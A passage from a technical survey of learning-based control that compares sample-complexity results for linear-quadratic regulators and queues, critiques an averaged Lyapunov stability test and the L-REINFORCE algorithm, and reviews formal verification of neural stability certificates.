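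The method suits simulators better than physical plants. Measuring the zero controller's cost at γ = 0.2 to within 1% requires 21 terms of the discounted sum, and by the last term the deviation has grown a million-fold. Starting at γ = 0.05 reduces the sum to three terms and the growth to fourfold, but later rounds also have to test controllers that do not yet stabilise the plant.

For nonlinear plants, the simulator must also shrink each next state by √γ, which no physical plant can do. The theorem here guarantees stability only near the target. In all 20 simulated trials with a pole balanced on a cart, the algorithm found a stabilising controller within nine rounds. The best controllers recovered from all starting deviations up to about 0.77, compared with 0.70 for the exact LQR feedback of the linearised plant. With training deviations of about 0.75, some runs diverged and learning failed.

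### A finite horizon instead of a discount

A newer method, from *Sample Complexity of Linear Quadratic Regulator Without Initial Stability* (Neshaei Moghaddam, Olshevsky and Gharesifard, 2025), avoids discounting by solving a problem with a finite number of steps, where even an unstable controller has finite cost. It learns the feedback for the last step first, fixes it, then learns the feedback for the step before, and so on. The feedback for the first step becomes the permanent controller.

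For the scalar plant, exact calculation with a final-state cost of 10x² gives k = 1.82, 1.65 and 1.62 in three backward steps. With no final cost, it gives k = 0, 1 and 1.5, so a horizon that is too short can leave the plant unstable, just as a small γ can. The theorem assumes that the final cost is at least as large as the optimal infinite-horizon cost, so a user who does not know the plant must choose a large final cost.

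Errors at each step carry over to the steps before it. Neshaei Moghaddam and colleagues found a mistake in an earlier analysis of this approach that had hidden the exponential growth of its error bound with the horizon. They measure errors with a distance that the exact backward step never increases, which gives linear growth and a total of about 1/ε² samples, up to logarithms. Their gradient estimate also needs only one cost measurement per starting state. Several earlier methods compared two controllers from exactly the same starting state, which is often impossible when that state is random.

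| Work | Quantity brought within ε | Stabilising controller needed at the start | Data, without logarithms of n or δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean and colleagues | relative excess cost | no | (n+p)/ε² experiments |
| Tu and Recht | relative error of one policy's value | yes | n²/((1−γ)²ε²) transitions |
| Krauth and colleagues | feedback matrix | yes | (n+p)³·log(1/ε)/ε² transitions |
| Neshaei Moghaddam and colleagues | feedback matrix | no | 1/ε² samples |

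Fast convergence to a discounted optimum does not guarantee closed-loop stability. Zhu and colleagues prove that an idealised policy-gradient method with exact gradients converges exponentially from every linear policy with finite discounted cost, including unstable ones. On the scalar plant at γ = 0.3, the average feedback would converge to the unstable optimum.

### When stabilisation needs exponentially many samples

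The constants in these polynomial bounds, such as M and C, depend on the plant and can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn* (2021) showed that identifying some classes of linear systems takes exponentially many samples. A controller may work without a complete model, so this result alone does not show that control is as hard. However, Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022) proved in *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* that stabilisation can also take exponentially many samples.

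For example, suppose a plant has two variables. The first follows x₁(t+1) = x₁(t) + αx₂(t), and the input sets x₂ directly. The input affects x₁ only through α, so a controller that uses the wrong sign for α pushes x₁ away from the target. The closer α is to zero, the longer it takes to determine its sign from noisy data.

Tsiamis and colleagues extend this to a chain of n variables, in which the input acts on the last one and each link multiplies the signal by μ < 1. The input is scaled by μ^(n−1) before it reaches the link with the unknown sign. With μ = 1/2, inputs and noise of variance 1, and δ = 0.05, any algorithm needs at least about 4^(n−1) samples, or roughly 240 for five variables, 250,000 for ten and 3 × 10¹¹ for twenty.

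The difficulty of stabilising a system depends on its controllability index, the number of steps before the inputs can influence every state variable independently. If each link has at least a minimum strength, the number of samples needed is at most exponential in this index. A plant with many variables can therefore still be easy to stabilise if it has enough inputs.

In that example, noise acts on only one variable, and Tsiamis and colleagues left open whether noise on all variables would make the problem easier by exciting the whole plant. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems* that it does not always help. They construct two plants that differ in a single entry of B, so slightly that their trajectories look almost identical, yet no single linear feedback stabilises both. With ten variables, one of which doubles at each step,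 and links of strength 1/4, the entries differ by only 0.002. Telling the plants apart well enough to stabilise either one with 95% probability takes at least a million samples when inputs and noise have equal variance.

Zeng and colleagues also simulated an easier version in which only that one entry is unknown. The trajectory length needed for ordinary LQR design to succeed in 90% of runs still grew exponentially with n. Estimating the entry to a given accuracy is easy here, but stability requires exponentially finer accuracy as n grows.

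### Queues

In a network of queues, the state is the number of jobs waiting in each queue, which has no upper limit. Random arrivals prevent the queues from settling at zero, so stability here means that their lengths do not drift to infinity. No finite sample can bound the error of an arbitrary table of values with infinitely many states. In 2020, Devavrat Shah, Qiaomin Xie and Zhi Xu therefore proposed stability as the goal of learning, requiring the state to remain in a bounded region with high probability. They assume the system has a Lyapunov function under the optimal policy, but the learner does not need to know it.

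*RL-QN* (2020) divides the state space at a threshold U. It learns a policy with a model-based method below U and uses a simple baseline rule above it. The average backlog approaches the optimum as U grows, because a stable queue rarely becomes long. If a job arrives with probability 0.4 per step and the server finishes one with probability 0.5, more than 20 jobs are waiting on only about one step in 4,000. Like the stabilising controller in LQR, the baseline brings the system back to the states where the learned policy applies.

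Queues can also be learned from less data because the current queue length, arrivals, and completed services determine the next queue length by arithmetic. *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Mixed Systems through Augmented Samples* (2023) uses this to turn one observed transition into artificial transitions for other queue lengths. Its extension to infinitely many lengths allows unbounded values, but requires the gap between every candidate value function and the optimal one to stay bounded outside a typical set of states. For queues, this assumption replaces the quadratic form that controls the value function far from the target in LQR.

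Without such structure, training can fail even when the optimal policy is stable. Pavse, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Stabilize Online Reinforcement Learning in Unbounded State Spaces*, found that deep reinforcement learning programs that directly minimised the distance to the target often learned policies that let the state drift far from it. The single queue above suggests one reason. If the cost per step is the queue length and γ = 0.99, the discounted cost from 1,000 waiting jobs is about 99,000, and serving at full rate lowers it by only about 10 per step. A 1% relative error in the learned values can easily hide this decrease, whereas in a stable linear loop the decrease grows in proportion to the value. To address the problem, Pavse and colleagues reshape the cost with a Lyapunov function and transform the unbounded state before passing it to the network.

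## Testing stability on sampled trajectories

The guarantees for linear plants and queues rely on structure that lets a learner predict behaviour far from its data. A general nonlinear plant may have no such structure, but an engineer can still run the closed loop and record its behaviour. Han and colleagues, who objected in 2026 that finite-sample theory does not address closed-loop stability, propose a test that needs only M recorded trajectories of T steps each. If the loop passes, their main theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that it is stable. However, the theorem requires the data to meet two conditions that cannot both hold.

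### A single averaged inequality

The theorem concerns mean square stability, which means that the average squared distance from the target tends to zero. The cost c(s) is the distance of state s from the target, capped at a level c̄ because the statistical argument needs bounded quantities. A candidate Lyapunov function L must lie between α₁c(s) and α₂c(s) for some positive constants. For a step from s_t to s_{t+1}, let

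ΔL = L(s_{t+1}) − L(s_t) + α₃c(s_t), with α₃ > 0.

The classical method requires ΔL to be at most zero at every state, which means infinitely many inequalities when the state space is continuous. Han and colleagues replace them with one, the decrease condition, which requires the average of ΔL over all MT recorded steps to be at most −ε.

The trajectories must also be long enough to represent the loop's long-run behaviour. This is the length condition:

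T ≥ (b₁/ε)^(1/(1−κ)), where b₁ = (α₂+α₃)c̄.

The exponent κ, which the paper writes as γ, lies between 0 and 1 and describes mixing. The distances between the state's distribution at each of the first T steps and the stationary distribution must add up to at most 2T^κ. If both conditions hold, the loop is mean square stable with a probability of at least

1 − exp(−2M((ε − 2b₁T^(κ−1))/b₂)²), where b₂ = (2α₂+α₃)c̄.

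This is Hoeffding's inequality for M independent trajectories. Here b₂ is the range of ΔL, and the term 2b₁T^(κ−1) accounts for stopping after T steps. With ε fixed, the number of trajectories needed to certify stability would grow only with log(1/δ), however many state variables the plant has.

### Why the conditions contradict each other

The contradiction takes a few lines to check. When the values of ΔL along one trajectory are added up, each L(s_t) between the first and last state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. What remains is

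L(s_{T+1}) − L(s₁) + α₃(c(s₁) + … + c(s_T)).

The decrease condition requires the average of this expression over the trajectories to be at most −εT. Its only negative term is −L(s₁), and L(s₁) is at most α₂c̄, so

ε ≤ α₂c̄/T.

Solving the length condition for ε gives

ε ≥ (α₂+α₃)c̄·T^κ/T.

T^κ is at least 1 when T ≥ 1, so the second limit is always above the first. The proof needs an ε twice as large as the length condition requires, because the confidence formula squares ε − 2b₁T^(κ−1) and is valid only if this difference is positive.

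The settings of the paper's experiment, balancing a pole on a cart, show how large the gap is. The experiment uses ε = 0.0001, α₃ = 0.005 and c̄ = 1,000, and L is at least 0.01 times the cost, so α₂ is at least 0.01. All runs start within a distance of about 1 from the target.

| α₂ | Largest T the decrease condition allows, any start | The same, for the experiment's starts | Smallest T the length condition allows |
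|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100,000 | 100 | 150,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,050,000 |
| 1 | 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,050,000 |

The last column uses κ = 0, the most favourable value. At κ = 0.5, its first entry rises to about 2 × 10¹⁰. The experiment used T = 250 and M = 20. Even without the length condition and the allowance for finite T, 20 trajectories at α₂ = 0.01 would give a confidence of only 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, and reaching 95% confidence would take about 9 × 10¹⁰ trajectories.

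These conditions come from the preprint. *Automatica* published the article in 2026 with the same abstract. A different length condition could not fix the test, because the problem is the averaged inequality. Under the stationary distribution, s_t and s_{t+1} have the same distribution, so the expected change in L is zero. The expected value of ΔL is then α₃ times the expected cost, which is never negative. It can be at most zero only if the state is already at the target with probability 1. Since L no longer appears in the inequality, checking the inequality means checking the conclusion directly, and no finite sample can confirm that a nonnegative average is exactly zero.

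A loop can also pass the decrease condition on short trajectories and still be unstable. Suppose a loop has two variables, y, which starts at 1 and halves at each step, and z, which starts at 0.01 and grows by 1% per step. Let L and c both equal |y| + |z|. With T = 250 and the same α₃, the average of ΔL is −0.0033, well below the required −0.0001. The fall in y outweighs the growth in z, which has reached only 0.12, but z keeps growing without limit. The loop would fail the test at T = 500. The theorem excludes this loop by assuming a stationary distribution, but an engineer testing for stability does not know whether that assumption holds.

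### The actor-critic predecessor

The averaged inequality comes from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Control with Stability Guarantee* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which states it for unlimited data. The proof uses the same cancellation to show that the average change in L tends to zero, and concludes that the expected cost does too. The deduction is valid, but it assumes something as strong as what it concludes.

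The algorithm in that paper, Lyapunov-based actor-critic (LAC), can still be useful. Its critic is a neural network, and L is the sum of the network's squared outputs, so L is never negative. Training fits L to either the discounted cost or the total cost of the next N steps. The actor minimises a weighted sum that includes the average of ΔL, and the weight on that average rises as long as the inequality fails. LAC takes this average over stored transitions, many of them from earlier policies, so the terms do not cancel as they do along the current policy's trajectories. The penalty therefore favours actions that lower L, although the theorem does not apply to such data.

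The 2020 experiments compared LAC with soft actor-critic, a standard deep reinforcement learning method, over ten training runs per task. On four simulated robot tasks, the two reached similar total costs. On a gene network, where the policy must make a protein's concentration follow a reference signal, all 20 test trajectories under LAC converged to the signal, while those under soft actor-critic diverged. On a second network, the soft actor-critic trajectories kept oscillating around the signal. When Han and colleagues changed the length of the pole in the cart-pole task after training, LAC kept the pole balanced and soft actor-critic failed in every variant, even though they had discarded the soft actor-critic runs that did not converge in training. This is good evidence that the penalty makes policies more robust, but it comes from simulated runs, and the theorem adds no guarantee to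 it.

### What L-REINFORCE does

The 2026 paper also introduces L-REINFORCE, a learning algorithm that modifies REINFORCE. REINFORCE is a classical policy-gradient method that weights the score of each action by the total cost that follows it. L-REINFORCE adds L(s_{T+1}), the Lyapunov value of the last state, to that total. The cancellation explains this extra term, because lowering the average of ΔL is the same as lowering a finite-horizon cost with L as the final cost. As in the previous section's scalar plant example, a large enough final cost can make a short horizon yield a stabilising controller. The objective of L-REINFORCE is therefore sensible for reasons unrelated to the theorem.

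In the cart-pole simulation, the policy pushes the cart with a force of −10, 0 or 10 newtons and has to keep the pole upright with the cart at position zero. From several starting positions, the L-REINFORCE policy brought the cart and pole close to this target. Under the REINFORCE policy, the cart did not settle and the pole kept swinging. L-REINFORCE found a better controller with these settings, but the comparison covers only one task and one baseline.

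It also does not show mean square stability. The policy uses a softmax, which gives each of the three forces a positive probability in every state. Even at the target, the policy sometimes pushes the cart away, so the mean squared distance cannot tend to zero. Quartz and colleagues avoid this problem by applying the policy's mean action after training. That is not possible with only three forces, and always choosing the most likely force would probably give practical stability at best.

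L-REINFORCE stops training once some α₃ makes the sampled average of ΔL fall below −ε. If α₃ can be arbitrarily small, meeting this condition shows little more than that L is lower at the end of the trajectories than at the start, by 0.025 on average for the settings above. The stopping rule also undermines the confidence bound. Hoeffding's inequality applies when the policy and L are chosen before the data are collected, but L-REINFORCE adjusts both until the sampled average meets the condition. Suppose an unstable policy has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. If a program tries 100 such policies on independent data, the chance that at least one passes is 99.4%.

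The usual remedy is to fix the policy, L and all constants, then record new trajectories for the test. If the test fails and the program trains again, the next attempt needs new data and must use part of the permitted failure probability δ. Alternatively, a bound can cover every candidate L at once. Both remedies work for a test that checks each state separately, but neither helps the averaged inequality.

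### Checking every state on a trajectory

In *Learning Stability Certificates from Data*, Boffi, Tu and colleagues (2020) analyse such a test for a noiseless plant with unknown dynamics. They record n trajectories from independent random starts. They then look for a function V that falls at the required rate, with some margin, at every point of every trajectory, so a fall at one state cannot offset a rise at another.

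Their bound holds even when V is chosen using the same trajectories that test it. If a given V fails on a fraction e of all trajectories, the probability that it passes on n independent ones is at most exp(−en). With N candidates, the probability that at least one such V passes is at most N·exp(−en). Setting this to δ gives e = ln(N/δ)/n. For a class of functions with k parameters, ln N is roughly proportional to k, so the bound on the failure rate for new trajectories is about k/n, ignoring logarithms and constants. Doubling the data roughly halves this bound, whereas the error in an estimated average falls only as 1/√n.

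In one experiment, Boffi and colleagues hit a simulated four-legged robot with a random force while a hand-tuned controller returned it to standing. They counted a failure when V did not fall as required at one or more of 199 steps, although the robot may still have recovered. After 50,000 training trajectories, a test on 10,000 others gave a median upper bound of 1.11% on the failure rate, with 99% confidence. The bound was 1.99% when they instead held out a tenth of the training data for the test. V failed on some of the 10,000 test trajectories, since the bound would otherwise have been 0.05%. The bound applies only to forces drawn from the same distribution as in the experiment.

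A low failure rate does not prove stability, because the exceptions could include trajectories that diverge. Boffi and colleagues therefore also assume incremental stability, which roughly requires trajectories that start close together to stay close. Under this assumption, if V falls along nearly all trajectories, it must also fall along nearby ones, except in a ball around the target. With p state variables, shrinking the ball's radius to ζ takes on the order of k/ζ^(2p) trajectories, so halving the radius takes 16 times as many for two variables and 4,096 times as many for six. The result gives a decay rate and a region for a loop already known to be incrementally stable, but it cannot establish that a loop is stable in the first place.

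Several later methods make the same trade-off. *Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* (2025) trains neural certificates on trajectories and bounds their failure rate with the scenario approach, which enforces a constraint on random samples and bounds the probability that a new sample violates it. *Data-driven stability analysis of switched linear systems with Sum of Squares guarantees*, by Rubbens, Wang and Jungers, uses linearity to deduce stability itself from finitely many trajectories, with a chosen confidence. For plants with random disturbances, *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) offers a strict version of its certificates and a statistical one, which works for more state variables but can fail on a small set of states.

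The problem is even harder when the noise distribution is unknown. In *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025) consider safety guarantees over many steps generally infeasible from samples alone, so they certify one step at a time. But as shown earlier, even a tiny risk at each step adds up over a long run.

### From samples to all states

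An engineer who knows how fast a function can vary can use checks at sampled states to prove how it behaves between them. Suppose a loop halves the deviation x from its target at each step, and let V = x². Each step changes V by −0.75x², and the slope of this change is at most 1.5 in size for x between −1 and 1. If the engineer checks points 0.01 apart, every state is within 0.005 of a checked point, so the changes in V at the two differ by at most 0.0075. V therefore falls at every state whose nearest checked point shows a fall of more than 0.0075, which covers states more than about 0.1 from the target. At this spacing, the check takes 200 points for one variable and 8 million for three.

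The limit on the slope is called a Lipschitz condition. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) explains that such a condition can remove the failure rate from the guarantee. With random samples, the guarantee still has a confidence level. But the engineer must know the Lipschitz constant of the closed loop, which is information about the plant that a finite sample does not provide.

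### Formal verification with a model

If the engineer has a model of the plant, a program can prove without sampling that V falls at every state of a region. A satisfiability-modulo-theories (SMT) solver such as dReal searches for a state where V does not fall, and either finds a candidate or proves that none exists. *α,β-CROWN*, a verifier for neural networks, computes bounds instead. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how it treats the policy, the model and V as one calculation. On a box of states, it finds a linear function that is never larger than the fall in V. If the function's smallest value on the box is positive, V falls throughout the box. Otherwise the program splits the box and tries again. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

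The same loop shows how splitting the range works with an even simpler kind of bound. For x between 0.1 and 1, V is at least 0.01 before the step and at most 0.25 after it, so these bounds don't show that V falls. For x between 0.1 and 0.19, V is at least 0.01 before the step and at most about 0.009 after it, so it must fall. Four such intervals cover the range from 0.1 to 1, because the upper end of each can be almost twice its lower end. Extending the range down to 0.001 takes ten intervals, and no finite number of them reaches 0.

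Verifiers usually leave out a small region around the target or allow a small tolerance there. This alone proves only practical stability, so a separate argument must cover the area near the target. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) combines the two for a simulated iron ball held up by a magnet. It uses the solver dReal to prove the Lyapunov conditions on a chosen domain, and the eigenvalues of the linearised loop to prove stability close to the target. Together, these results prove that the controller stabilises the ball at the desired height.

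As with learned values, the proof covers only starting states in a set {V < c}, which here must lie inside the box. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) found that training failed when V was required to decrease over the whole box, because a search could always find counterexamples. The test system was a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables. The paper's new formulation produced verified regions for this quadrotor, and the first formal neural certificate for a version that senses its surroundings with six lidar rays instead of observing its state directly.

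Networks are easier to verify if they are trained with verification in mind. An older approach adds each counterexample to the training data and trains again. Shi (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, instead trains the networks to improve the bounds that the verifier will later compute, and splits boxes that are hard to verify during training. On the lidar quadrotor, this cut verification time by a factor of more than 11 and made the certified region 164 times larger. If that figure compares six-dimensional volumes, the region would be about 2.3 times larger in each direction.

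High-dimensional plants remain difficult. A ball that touches all sides of a box fills 79% of it in two dimensions, 8% in six and 0.03% in twelve. In high dimensions, random training states in a large box therefore almost always fall outside the region that the controller can stabilise. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) uses gradients to search for informative states and gradually enlarges the training box. Verification was still the main challenge in July 2026, according to *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026). Interval bounds are often useless on large domains, and SMT solvers become too slow as problems grow. The paper's method uses bounds on the network's derivatives to make each box easier to verify.

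### The model and the plant

A formal proof concerns the model, so its value depends on how well the model describes the plant. Osinenko, Beckenbach and colleagues (2020), in *A reinforcement learning method with closed-loop stability guarantee*, assume a known model and a known function that some input can always decrease. At each sampling time, their actor-critic method may choose only inputs that lower the critic's value by a set amount, up to small tolerances. They prove practical stability under these conditions. *KCRL* starts without a model and learns the dynamics to within a confidence interval. It guarantees a stabilising policy after finitely many interactions, provided its features can represent the dynamics.

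The model can also be a neural network. A benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) uses a small network trained to approximate the planar quadrotor. The verifier must prove that V falls in randomly chosen rings, each between two level sets of V. A successful proof applies to the network, and it extends to the quadrotor only if the fall in V exceeds the effect of the network's error on V. Near the target, a fixed model error has the same effect as the rounded inputs in the first section, so the proof guarantees at best practical stability. A bound on the model's error must hold at every state in the region, so if the model comes from data, the engineer again needs a smoothness assumption or known structure to cover the states between the samples.
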